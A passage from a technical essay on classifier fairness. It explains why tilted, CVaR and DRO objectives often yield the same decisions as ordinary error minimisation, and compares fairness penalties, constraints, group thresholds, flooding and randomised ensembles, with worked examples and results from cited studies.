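the minimum over v of: v + E[ρ(L − v)],

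where ρ is a function that the developer chooses. Taking ρ(u) = u gives the mean, ρ(u) = max(u, 0)/τ gives CVaR, and ρ(u) = (exp(t × u) − 1)/t gives the tilted value. With the zero-one loss, the expression for a fixed v becomes

v + ρ(−v) + e × (ρ(1 − v) − ρ(−v)).

This is a straight line in e, and its slope can't be negative if ρ never decreases. Lowering the error therefore never raises the expression at any v, and so never raises its minimum over v. If ρ is strictly increasing, as it is for the tilted value, lowering the error always lowers the criterion, so tilted ERM and error have the same minimisers.

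Dropping the requirement that ρ never decreases does not help much with the zero-one loss. For example, the variance of the losses is e × (1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it is 0.09 whether a model errs on 10% or 90% of cases. Holland shows that minimising an asymmetric version of the variance also leads to either the lowest error in the set of models or the highest.

Randomised classifiers can have a lower CVaR without a lower average error, as Zhai and colleagues show. A single model with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 over the worst 10% of cases, because those cases are its mistakes. Suppose instead that a developer has five models, each with 90% accuracy, and that at least four of the five get any given case right. If the developer picks one at random for each prediction, nobody has more than a 20% chance of a wrong decision. Measured by expected loss, CVaR drops from 1 to 0.2, while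 accuracy stays at 90%. Zhai and colleagues also prove that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic model with the same average error. But randomising only improves people's chances before a model is picked. One person in ten still gets a wrong decision, and an applicant may not think it fairer that a random choice of model determined who that was.

These results also do not apply to worst-group error, which depends on more than the overall error e. With two equally large groups, an overall error of 10% could mean 10% in each group, or 0% in one and 20% in the other.

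### Robust training as a steeper loss

Developers train on surrogate losses, which can take any positive value. Two models with the same error can then have very different loss distributions, and a model with a higher error can have a lower average loss, as models A and B did earlier. The argument from e alone no longer works.

Its replacement relies on the theory of surrogate losses that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) developed for the ordinary average in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. The central condition is that the loss be classification-calibrated, meaning that for each input taken separately, the score with the lowest expected loss leads to the same decision as the Bayes-optimal classifier. This is different from the calibration of probabilities. A convex margin loss, which depends only on y × s, is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a negative slope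 at zero.

Hu and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that DRO preserves this property if the model is unrestricted, the developer knows the true distribution of the data, the f-divergence is differentiable, and the loss is classification-calibrated. The loss must also be either a margin loss or, with more than two classes, a loss that treats all classes alike. Under these assumptions, every solution of the DRO problem makes the Bayes-optimal decision at almost all inputs that have nonzero weight under the worst-case reweighting, and at least one solution does so everywhere. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and bounded losses, every solution does so everywhere, because the reweighting never reduces a weight to zero.

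This is surprising because a large enough reweighting can change the best decision. For the loan applicants of whom 70% repay, predicting default would be optimal only if each defaulter had more than 7/3 times the weight of each repayer, making defaulters the weighted majority. But a classifier that predicts default has a higher loss on repayers than on defaulters, so moving some weight from defaulters to repayers would raise its weighted loss. This would also make the weights more equal, which brings them no further from the original data and keeps them in the allowed set. The reweighting that favoured defaulters was therefore not the worst case. Hu and colleagues' proof generalises this contradiction.

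Their Theorem 3 drops the unrestricted model and the known distribution. It applies to any model that gradient methods can train, including a deep network, as long as it produces a single score. Hu and colleagues call one loss steeper than another if

slope of the steeper loss = h(original loss) × slope of the original loss,

where h is never negative, never decreases and isn't constant. A steeper loss puts relatively more emphasis on cases that already have high losses. The exponential loss, exp(−y × s), is steeper than the logistic loss, for example. The theorem states that for every stationary point of the DRO objective, meaning a setting of the model at which the gradient vanishes, there is a steeper loss for which ordinary ERM has the same stationary point. If the model is linear and the loss is convex, that point is the global optimum of both problems.

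For tilted ERM, h(L) is the weight exp(t × L), so the steeper loss is exp(t × L)/t, which the online version uses. For DRO in general, h depends on the stationary point, so a developer can't write down the equivalent loss before training.

Hu and colleagues show that the steeper loss is usually still convex and classification-calibrated, and that it always is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They infer that robust training of a classifier has the same target as ordinary training, the classifier that is best for the training distribution. This inference is weaker than the theorem when the model is limited, because two classification-calibrated losses are only guaranteed to lead to the same decisions when the model is unrestricted. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that consistency can fail for linear classifiers even when some linear classifier makes the optimal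 decision at every input. Theorem 3 therefore shows that DRO is a form of ERM with a different loss, but not that it produces the same classifier as ERM with the original loss.

Hu and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the difference. They trained linear models on eight datasets, using 50 random splits of each. DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points, so the objective did change these models' decisions, but made them worse. DRO gained nothing on worst-case zero-one loss either, since that loss never falls as error rises. It did achieve the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, so the optimisation was working. Hu and colleagues suspect that the steeper loss made the models too sensitive to outliers.

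### Holland's theorem for tilted objectives

Holland's Proposition 10 applies to tilted ERM directly. It makes these assumptions:

- There are two classes.
- The loss is a margin loss, and it is convex, never negative, and differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The logistic and exponential losses qualify.
- The criterion has the form given above, with a function ρ that is convex, differentiable and strictly increasing, with ρ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. A best threshold v exists for every model.
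- The model is unrestricted.

Under these assumptions, any model that minimises the criterion also minimises the error, and if a sequence of models approaches the minimum of the criterion, their errors approach the minimum error.

This collapse is stronger than the one Zhai and colleagues proved for CVaR. Under CVaR, an error minimiser is always among the optimal models, but other models might be optimal too, and a developer might prefer one of those. Under the tilted objective, every optimal model minimises error, whether or not that was the developer's aim.

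For tilted ERM the proof is short. Minimising the tilted value is, as before, the same as minimising the average of exp(t × L). If the original loss is φ(y × s), the new one is exp(t × φ(y × s)). It is still a convex margin loss, because the exponential is convex and increasing. Its slope at zero is

t × exp(t × φ(0)) × φ′(0),

where φ′(0) is the slope of the original loss at zero. The first two factors are positive and the third is negative, so the slope is negative, and Bartlett and colleagues' theory implies that the new loss is consistent. In other words, a tilt turns one consistent surrogate loss into another.

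The argument for other criteria in the family needs an extra step. For a fixed v, the same reasoning applies to the modified loss v + ρ(φ(y × s) − v). But the best v can change from one model to the next, so the modified loss can change along a sequence of models. Holland shows that the best v stays within a bounded range as the criterion approaches its minimum, and that the penalty for excess error varies continuously with v. The penalty therefore can't shrink to zero along the sequence while some excess error remains.

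CVaR doesn't meet the assumptions, because its ρ is flat below zero, so lowering a loss that is already below the threshold doesn't improve the objective. Suppose that only 10% of the applicants with a certain record repay, that they must all get the same score, and that the objective is the logistic loss averaged over the worst 10%. If the score is negative, which predicts default, the worst 10% are the people who repay. If it is positive, the worst 10% are all defaulters. Their loss is above log 2 in both cases, so the best score is exactly zero, which gives everyone a loss of log 2. Holland's convention treats a score of zero as a positive decision, so this CVaR-optimal model approves everybody with that record and is wrong 90% of the time, while the lowest possible error is 10%.

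CVaR avoids this collapse if the fraction is large enough. When it averages the worst 50% of losses in the same example, the best model reports a 20% chance of repayment and predicts default. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) studies the average of the k largest losses, which is CVaR on a finite sample, and proves that the decisions agree with the Bayes-optimal ones when the fraction is large enough relative to the lowest average surrogate loss. But the example gives no reason to think that avoiding the collapse makes a model fairer.

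### What a tilt does to the scores

The theorem concerns decisions, which depend only on the sign of the score. Tilting still changes the scores, by an amount that can be calculated for the logistic loss.

Suppose that the positive outcome has probability p at some input. The exponential of t times the logistic loss is (1 + exp(−y × s)) to the power t. Since an unrestricted model can choose the score at each input separately, the best score s minimises

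p × (1 + exp(−s))^t + (1 − p) × (1 + exp(s))^t.

Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that 1 + exp(s) equals exp(s) × (1 + exp(−s)), leaves

p × exp(−s) = (1 − p) × exp(t × s).

Solving for s gives

s = log(p/(1 − p)) / (1 + t).

Without a tilt, the score is the logarithm of the true odds, and converting it back into a probability gives p. A tilt of t divides that score by 1 + t. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, derive an equivalent formula for a loss called alpha-loss. With alpha set to 1/(1 + t), alpha-loss is a shifted and rescaled version of the tilted logistic loss. They prove that alpha-loss is classification-calibrated at every setting, and that its optimum recovers the true probability only when alpha is 1, meaning no tilt. Their formula also shows that a tilt of 1 turns the logistic loss into the exponential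 loss, which the older boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses.

| True probability | Reported, t = 0 | Reported, t = 1 | Reported, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The tilt pulls every reported probability towards one half, because a confident model has a very high loss whenever the unlikely outcome happens. No probability crosses one half, so a developer who predicts the more likely outcome makes the same decisions at any tilt. But the model is no longer calibrated. Among people given a score of 0.61 by the model with t = 4, 90% have the positive outcome.

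Many institutions use a decision threshold other than one half. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repaying is at least 0.7. To reach that threshold, an applicant needs a true probability of 0.70 with no tilt, 0.845 at t = 1 and 0.986 at t = 4. The lender would approve an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying if it used the untilted model, but not if it used either tilted model.

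With a cutoff below one half, the shift goes the other way. If a clinic follows up every patient with a reported risk of at least 20%, it will follow up everyone whose true risk is above about 6% when it uses a model with t = 1, and everyone above about 0.1% when it uses one with t = 4.

These changes could affect a parity metric, but not in any particular direction. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

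| True chance of repaying | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 30 | 50 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, the untilted model approves 60 people in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. The model with t = 1 approves only the applicants with a 95% chance, 30 in group 1 and 10 in group 2, so the tilt opens a gap of 20 percentage points. If group 2 had instead consisted of 30 people with a 95% chance and 70 with a 40% chance, the same tilt would have closed a gap of 30 points.

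In either case, the lender could have made the same decisions with the untilted model by raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.845. Tilting an unrestricted model preserves the order of the applicants, so it has the same effect as moving the cutoff for everyone. A developer who knows t can also undo the tilt by multiplying each score by 1 + t. If a different cutoff would be fairer, choosing it openly seems preferable to changing it through the training objective, partly because the untilted model's probabilities keep their ordinary meaning.

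### From the theorem to fairness

Holland cautiously remarks after Proposition 10 that the result suggests tilted ERM "may not always be a trustworthy choice" with highly expressive models when a metric is at odds with error.

Part of this follows from the theorem. Only one decision minimises error at each input, except where the two outcomes are equally likely. An unrestricted tilted model that decides by the sign of the score therefore approves the same people as an unrestricted ERM model. Both have the same approval rate, true positive rate and error in every group. If the ERM model violates demographic parity by 31 points, the tilted one does too, whatever the value of t.

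The theorem gives no reason to prefer ERM, however, since ERM leads to the same decisions. It is a reason not to expect a benefit from the tilt, but it doesn't show that the tilt does harm. It also doesn't establish that fairness conflicts with error in any particular application. Holland cites earlier work for the existence of such trade-offs and doesn't measure fairness or interpretability. The inference is even weaker for interpretability, because two models can make identical decisions while one uses three rules and the other uses millions of weights.

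Holland's theorem also leaves out problems with more than two classes and losses that treat the two kinds of mistake differently, both of which Holland names as future work. Like Hu and colleagues' results, the theorem concerns criteria that weight individual cases, so it doesn't cover several of the tilted ERM experiments described earlier, which applied the tilt to the average losses of classes, devices or demographic groups. Holland also proves that non-monotonic criteria, which can rise when losses fall, can avoid the collapse.

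Holland attributes the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues' successes on imbalanced data to the limited expressive power of models in practice and, more importantly, to developers' limited ability to optimise an objective that is usually non-convex. Holland adds that when a model's effective capacity is limited, it is easy to find cases where the surrogate objective and the error disagree. This reply is reasonable, but it also limits where the warning applies. If tilted ERM helps because real models fall short of the theoretical limit, a developer can't determine from the theorem alone whether a particular network is close enough to that limit for the benefit to disappear.

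A simulation by Sypherd and colleagues suggests that a shortage of data can matter as well. They trained linear classifiers to separate points drawn from two round clouds of equal spread, with 98 training examples from one cloud and 2 from the other. Averaged over 100 runs, the boundary learned with alpha at 0.65 (a tilt of about 0.54) was closer than the untilted one to the boundary that is best when both classes are equally common. With balanced and clean training data, the average boundaries coincided.

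Limited capacity can't explain this result. For two clouds of this kind, the true log-odds are a linear function of the input, so a linear model can represent both the untilted and tilted optima, which have the same boundary. The difference must come from having only two examples of the rare class, or from stopping training before it fully converged. With enough data from the same imbalanced mixture and complete optimisation, the tilted classifier would reach the same boundary as the untilted one, and the rare class would lose its advantage.

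## The case for putting the fairness metric into the objective

A sufficiently flexible classifier makes the same decisions whether a developer trains it on a tilted objective or on the average loss. A developer who wants different decisions needs another method, and the most direct is to put the fairness metric itself into the training objective or enforce it on the finished model.

A term that compares two groups changes which decisions are best, even for an unrestricted model. Suppose that a lender's applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, that the model can see who belongs to which, and that the lender minimises

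error + λ × (approval rate in group 1 − approval rate in group 2),

where group 1 has the higher approval rate and λ sets how heavily the gap counts. Approving an applicant whose chance of repaying is p, instead of refusing them, changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2p. In group 2, each approval also earns a credit of 2λ for narrowing the gap. (The factor of 2 is there because the group is only half of the applicants.) The lender should therefore approve people in group 2 whenever p is above 1/2 − λ. By the same reasoning, people in group 1 need a p above 1/2 + λ. At λ = 0.1, the cutoffs are 40% and 60%, and a larger λ moves them further apart for as long as group 1 still has the higher approval rate. A tilt on individual losses can't do this, because group membership doesn't enter into it.

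### Penalties, constraints and separate thresholds

In practice, developers can't train directly on a gap in approval rates, for the same reason they can't train on the zero-one loss, so they penalise a gap in predicted probabilities instead. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a penalty of this kind for equalized odds. For each group, it adds up the predicted probabilities of a positive outcome over the people whose true outcome was negative, and divides by the size of the group. The difference between the two groups stands in for the gap in false positive rates. A similar term covers false negatives. The developer multiplies both terms by a chosen weight and adds them to the average loss.

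The penalty only roughly matches equalized odds. If 20% of defaulters in each group get a loan, and one group has 40 defaulters per 100 applicants while the other has 70, the false positive rates are equal but the penalty is still 0.06.

MinDiff, a method in TensorFlow's responsible AI toolkit, penalises the distance between two groups' score distributions, counting only people whose true outcome was positive. If the distributions are identical, any threshold gives both groups the same true positive rate, so equal opportunity holds.

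With a penalty, the developer has to guess a weight that produces an acceptable gap. A constraint states the acceptable gap directly, and training then finds the weight. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, do this with a minimax game. Equal opportunity becomes two inequalities: group 1's true positive rate must not exceed group 2's, and group 2's must not exceed group 1's. Each inequality has its own weight, called a multiplier. Training alternates between two steps:

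- Adjust the network to lower its loss plus the weighted violations, using a smooth surrogate for the violations.
- Raise the multiplier of the inequality that the network currently violates, and lower the other one.

The second step needs no surrogate because it computes the rates that have to match from the network's actual decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for wide two-layer networks, both the excess loss and the violation shrink during training. But some violation can remain because the method caps the multipliers, and raising the cap slows convergence.

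Hardt and colleagues' method leaves training unchanged and gives each group its own decision threshold afterwards. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that tries many pairs of thresholds on validation data and keeps the one with the lowest error among those whose gap in false negative rates is within a set limit.

The hypothetical lender who approved 54 of 60 good applicants in group 1 and 24 of 30 in group 2 could use this method to achieve equal opportunity. Suppose that lowering the threshold for group 2 adds three people who would repay and five who would default. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 90%, and the number of mistakes among the 200 applicants rises from 27 to 29. Raising the threshold for group 1 instead might exclude six people who would repay and three who would default. Both rates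 are then 80%, with 30 mistakes. The method would lower the threshold for group 2, but only because that produces fewer mistakes. With slightly different numbers, it would refuse more people in group 1 instead.

Separate thresholds require the developer to know each person's group when the decision is made, whereas a penalty or constraint requires this information only during training. This difference matters legally because, as Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) caution in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, some jurisdictions forbid using different classification methods for different protected groups in certain tasks, such as hiring. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

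Where the law allows it, Dwork and colleagues would go further and train a separate classifier for each group. In their extreme example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. A separate linear classifier for each group makes no mistakes, but a single linear classifier cannot do better than chance on both groups at once. Even if group membership is one of its inputs, it must give the feature the same weight for everyone.

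Their procedure trains several classifiers per group, each approving a different number of people, and then searches for the combination that best balances accuracy and fairness. They tested it on 47 public datasets, using the first two-valued feature in each in place of a sensitive attribute. It improved performance on many of them and reduced it on far fewer. But the procedure only helps when the classifier's capacity is limited. A decision tree of unlimited size can already treat the groups separately, so training a separate tree for each group adds nothing.

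### Why penalties fade in large networks

Veldanda and colleagues tested how well MinDiff works in networks of different sizes. In one task, the networks had to tell whether the person in a photograph was blond, using CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. About 15% of the photographs show a blond person, and only 6% of those show a man, so an ordinary network misses a far larger share of blond men than of blond women. The researchers varied the width of an 18-layer network from 1 to 64 channels in its first block and found that it could interpolate the training data at widths of about 11 or more.

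| Width | Error, no penalty | False-negative gap, no penalty | Error, MinDiff | False-negative gap, MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 48.8 points | 5.5% | 37.1 points |
| 7 | 5.1% | 47.4 points | 5.5% | 43.1 points |
| 9 | 5.3% | 44.8 points | 5.5% | 42.4 points |
| 13 | 5.5% | 42.8 points | 5.7% | 43.1 points |
| 19 | 5.4% | 44.0 points | 5.5% | 41.3 points |
| 64 | 5.0% | 42.5 points | 5.4% | 41.6 points |

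The MinDiff columns show results for a penalty weight of 1.5, the highest of the three tested. The penalty narrowed the gap by almost 12 points at width 5 but made almost no difference above the interpolation threshold.

The results for small networks are less consistent than this summary suggests. At widths 7 and 9, the 95% confidence intervals with and without the penalty overlap. At width 7, a lighter weight of 0.5 reduced the gap further, to 40.3 points, so a heavier penalty didn't reliably produce a smaller gap. Even in the best result in the table, the error rate for blond men is 37 points higher than for blond women.

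The pattern was clearer on Waterbirds, where Veldanda and colleagues treated the background as the sensitive attribute. They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, mapped the output to between 10 and 10,000 random features, and trained a logistic regression on those features. The model began to interpolate the training data at 400 features. Below that point, a heavier fairness penalty substantially reduced the false-negative gap and slightly lowered accuracy, but above it the penalty changed neither.

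The penalty fades once the network fits every training image, because every blond person in the training set, man or woman, then has a predicted probability of being blond close to 1. The two score distributions coincide, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. In a large network trained on CelebA, this happened after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps. The network had learned the labels of the few blond men in the training set without learning to recognise new ones.

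Veldanda and colleagues note that the argument applies to any metric based on mistakes, but not to demographic parity. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other repay, a lending model that fits its training data perfectly approves the two groups at those same rates. The gap in approval rates on the training data is still 30 points, so a penalty on that gap stays active.

Cherepanova and colleagues had found a similar problem a year earlier with other penalties. They trained a 121-layer network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its area under the curve (AUC) for men and women. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to one without it. The table shows averages over the five conditions. The gap is the average of the five separate gaps, so it can exceed the difference between the average AUCs for men and women.

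| Objective | Gap, training | Gap, validation | Gap, test | AUC for men, test | AUC for women, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.816 | 0.781 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.847 | 0.843 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.761 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 | 0.817 | 0.765 |

With the equalized-odds penalty, the test gap nearly doubled and performance fell for both sexes. The researchers conclude that fairness penalties can make a large network less fair. However, the test set has only 234 images. On the validation set, which has about 44,700, none of the penalties moved the gap by more than 0.004, so it is safer to conclude that they had very little effect. The demographic parity result also doesn't contradict Veldanda and colleagues, because that penalty is meant to equalize rates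 of positive predictions, which the table doesn't measure.

The equal-loss penalty seems to be an exception, since it narrowed the test gap and raised the average AUC for both sexes. But Cherepanova and colleagues found that the disparity between age groups grew at the same time. They attribute this to the flexibility of large networks, whose decision boundaries can shift to reduce the gap between the groups being compared while harming people in other groups.

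One remedy is to apply the penalty to data that the network hasn't already fitted. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the whole network on held-out data, but it overfitted those data too. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, had more success by retraining only the last layer. After ordinary training, they freeze the other layers and fit a new last layer with a fairness penalty, using a small dataset that has equal numbers from every combination of group and label.

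This can work only if the frozen layers already contain the information needed to classify the minority correctly. To check, Mao and colleagues took an ordinary CelebA network with a mean accuracy of 94.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 26.8%. They cut the hair out of 29,300 photographs, placed it on a grey background, and retrained the last layer on just 428 of these images. On the rest, the worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. The two test sets differ, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the new layer, but the network had clearly learned what blond hair looks like.

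In the main comparison on CelebA, training only the last layer with the fairness penalty improved every fairness metric compared with training the full network with it, and the results carried over better from training to test images. Adding the penalty to the last layer reduced accuracy somewhat. The method works because a single layer has far fewer weights with which to memorise exceptions.

### Keeping the training loss above zero

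Veldanda and colleagues' own remedy was to stop the network from fitting its training data so closely. One way is early stopping, which ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is another. They also tried flooding, which replaces the average loss with

|average loss − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. While the average loss is above b, training proceeds as usual. Whenever it falls below b, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss therefore hovers around b, and the network keeps making imperfect predictions that the fairness penalty can act on.

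To compare the methods, the researchers gave every trained network separate thresholds for men and women that kept the false-negative gap within 10 points, then measured its error.

| Training on CelebA | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weight decay (0.001) | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
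| MinDiff and flooding (b = 0.1) | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

With flooding or early stopping, the largest network had the lowest error, as large networks normally do. The best method depended on the data. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only slightly, and early stopping and weight decay did best. Basing early stopping on the total validation loss, including the penalty, raised the error at width 64 from 4.70% to 6.80%.

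Two other features of the table weaken the case for MinDiff. At all three widths, separate thresholds without a penalty did at least as well as thresholds combined with MinDiff alone. The table also has no row for flooding or early stopping without MinDiff. Some or all of the improvement might come from better regularisation, with fairness coming from the thresholds.

Holland arrived at flooding from a different direction. A tilted objective collapses into error minimisation partly because it always rewards lower losses. Holland therefore considers non-monotonic criteria, which hold losses near a chosen level θ. Flooding does this for the average loss. A variant called softened ascent-descent, or SoftAD, does it for each example by minimising the average of

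√((L − θ)² + 1) − 1.

At θ = 0.2, an example with a loss of 2.0 pulls the network towards a lower loss with a weight of 0.87, while an example with a loss of 0.05 pushes it towards a higher loss with a weight of 0.15. The hard example still has more influence, but training doesn't reward ever greater confidence on the easy one.

Holland's Proposition 13 gives conditions under which such criteria can avoid the collapse. It keeps the assumptions of the theorem about tilted objectives, including the unrestricted model. It also assumes that the lowest possible error is zero, and that the surrogate loss has no upper limit and never increases as the margin y × s grows. Under these assumptions, there is some level θ at which no error-minimising classifier minimises the criterion.

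The proof uses a very high θ. With the logistic loss, the loss on a correct decision is at most log 2, about 0.69. If θ is above that, a classifier without mistakes can't reach an average loss of θ, but one that makes confident mistakes can. For SoftAD, Holland sets θ at 1.31 and uses a classifier that is wrong about everyone by the same margin, so that every loss equals θ.

The conclusion does not follow at the levels developers use. With θ = 0.1 in the same idealised setting, a perfect classifier can minimise both criteria by giving every example a score of 2.25 on the correct side, which makes every loss 0.1. Only perfect classifiers minimise the SoftAD criterion, so using it amounts to minimising error. Classifiers that make some mistakes can also minimise the Flooding criterion, provided their average loss is 0.1, but the criterion does not favour the fairer ones among them.

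Even when a criterion avoids the error minimiser, fairness is a separate matter. The always-wrong classifier in Holland's proof is useless, yet it satisfies equalized odds exactly, because its true positive rate is 0% and its false positive rate is 100% in every group. In the experiments, Holland compared accuracy, average loss and the size of the weights, and left fairness as an open question.

Flooding does not distinguish between blond men and blond women. In Veldanda and colleagues' experiment, the penalty and the thresholds targeted the difference between these groups, and flooding at most kept the penalty active for longer. Flooding can't guarantee even that, because a flexible enough network could give every training image a loss of exactly 0.1, which would reach the flood level and make the penalty zero again.

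### Choosing a classifier at random

A minimax game may never settle on one network. When the network favours one group, the multipliers push it towards the other until it overshoots, and then they push it back. Chen and colleagues observed this oscillation when they trained a two-layer network to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants. They required equal recall for Black and white defendants, meaning that the model had to flag the same share of reoffenders in each group. Because the network oscillated, they kept several versions from different stages of training and chose one at random for each prediction.

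| Classifier | Test accuracy | Recall, Black defendants | Recall, white defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65.6% | 50.0% | 28.9% | 21.1 points |
| Constraint, final network | 67.2% | 66.1% | 36.8% | 29.3 points |
| Constraint, random choice among all saved networks | 63.4% | 46.3% | 41.0% | 5.3 points |
| Constraint, random choice between two networks | 66.0% | 48.8% | 41.4% | 7.4 points |

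The final network alone was less fair than one trained without a constraint, because training happened to stop at a bad moment in the cycle. Choosing randomly between just two networks cut the gap by almost two thirds without lowering accuracy. On the training data, the gap for this pair was only 0.2 points, so some of the improvement was lost on new defendants. Training accuracy was only about 75%, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work in a network that fits its training data perfectly.

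Randomisation also offers a way around the collapse of CVaR under the zero-one loss, as in the example where choosing among five models cut the CVaR from 1 to 0.2. Zhai and colleagues turned this into a training method, Boosted CVaR Classification. Boosting trains a series of models, each on data that give more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. In their faster version, an example's weight is proportional to

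exp(η × number of earlier models that misclassified it),

which is the exponential weighting of tilted ERM applied to a count of mistakes. At the setting they used, η = 1, an example that five earlier models got wrong has about 148 times the weight of one that they all got right. After training, the method solves a linear program on validation data to find how often to use each model so that the CVaR is as low as possible.

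They trained 50 or 100 models on each of four datasets, including COMPAS and CelebA. The random ensemble did much better than a single ERM model when they measured CVaR over a small worst fraction of examples. Over a large fraction, where CVaR is close to the ordinary error, it did about the same, because the linear program put nearly all the probability on the first ERM model. Most of the benefit came from the first 30 models, which took three to six times as long to train as one ERM model. They would have needed at least 500 models to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the theoretical limit on 50,000 examples.

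Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that people could exploit a random classifier by trying repeatedly. If one model in five would approve an unqualified credit card applicant, someone who applies ten times has an 89% chance of at least one approval. Chen and colleagues are concerned that random decisions violate the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. The method also measures how the worst-off individuals fare rather than the gap between groups, so it can't directly target a parity metric.

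### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Dwork and colleagues argue that a good measure of unfairness can be a bad thing to optimise. Their example is a teacher who plans a semester's lessons to close the gap between two groups of pupils. If no curriculum can bring the weaker group up to the stronger group's level in that time, the surest way to close the gap is to teach the stronger group badly.

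They make the point precise with a joint loss for two groups whose average losses are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂:

(1 − λ) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + λ × |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|.

The sum of two numbers plus the difference between them is twice the larger one, so the joint loss equals

2λ × max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) + (1 − 2λ) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

If λ is at most 1/2, neither coefficient is negative, so raising a group's loss never improves the objective. If λ is above 1/2, the coefficient of the total loss is negative, and raising the better-off group's loss can improve the objective. Williamson and Menon's standard-deviation penalty had the same problem when its weight was too large.

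At λ = 1/2, the joint loss is again the group DRO objective, and below 1/2 it is a mixture of that objective and the total loss. A developer who penalises a gap in losses but refuses to reward harm therefore returns to a worst-case objective, applied to groups.

Penalties on other gaps have different limits. Dwork and colleagues show that a demographic parity penalty never rewards less accurate decisions if the number of approvals in each group stays the same. But the penalty can change that number. For example, the lender with cutoffs of 40% and 60% refuses people in group 1 with a 55% chance of repaying, whom it would have approved without the penalty.

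Some of the experiments improved fairness partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. In Cherepanova and colleagues' X-ray study, the equal-loss penalty reduced the AUC gap between men and women in detecting lung consolidation from 0.088 to 0.016, mostly by lowering the AUC for men from 0.896 to 0.835. The AUC for women rose only from 0.808 to 0.819. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 234 test images, and the averages over all five conditions rose for both sexes. Zhai and colleagues also report that their ensembles improved the worst cases by lowering accuracy on the majority, and they leave open how far that is just.

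In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gap closed mainly because recall rose by 12.5 points for white defendants, while it fell by 1.2 points for Black defendants. A positive prediction here means that the model expects someone to reoffend, so higher recall means that it flags more white defendants. Whether this counts as levelling up depends on what the court does with the prediction.

Dwork and colleagues don't rule out levelling down. Where equal treatment is the primary requirement, they say, people might prefer a lottery to any inequity. In most other cases, a developer can avoid levelling down by limiting the weight on the gap. With separate thresholds, the developer can do this more directly by allowing only changes that favour the group the model currently serves worse. For the lender, this means approving three more good applicants in group 2 and taking on five more defaults, a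 trade-off the lender can see and decide whether to accept.

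## Whether trained neural networks behave like the unrestricted model

Holland's theorem about tilted objectives assumes a model that can give each input any score. Holland also considers the opposite extreme, where a developer can choose between only two rules and a tilt can reverse every decision.

### Two rules and a distant point

Each case is a point in the plane. Suppose that 90% of cases lie at (−1, 1), where the true label is +1, or at (1, −1), where it is −1. The other 10% lie farther out at (2, −2), where it is +1. (Holland's version leaves the distance and the percentages open.) Rule 1 scores a case by subtracting the first coordinate from the second, and rule 2 reverses the sign of that score. Rule 1 gets the common cases right, with scores of size 2, and the distant ones wrong, with scores of size 4. Rule 2 does the reverse. With the logistic loss, the two rules compare as follows.

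| Quantity | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the common 90% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Loss on the distant 10% | 4.018 | 0.018 |
| Error | 10% | 90% |
| Mean loss (ERM) | 0.516 | 1.916 |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 1.884 | 2.035 |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 2.869 | 2.075 |

At t = 2, exp(2 × loss) under rule 1 is 1.29 for the common cases and about 3,091 for the distant ones. The average is 0.9 × 1.29 + 0.1 × 3,091, or about 310, and half its logarithm is 2.87. Under rule 2, the average is 0.9 × 70.4 + 0.1 × 1.04, or about 63, and half its logarithm is 2.07. So rule 1, which has 10% error, has the lower objective under ERM and at a tilt of 1, but rule 2, which has 90% error, has the lower objective at a tilt of 2. The ranking changes at a tilt of about 1.1.

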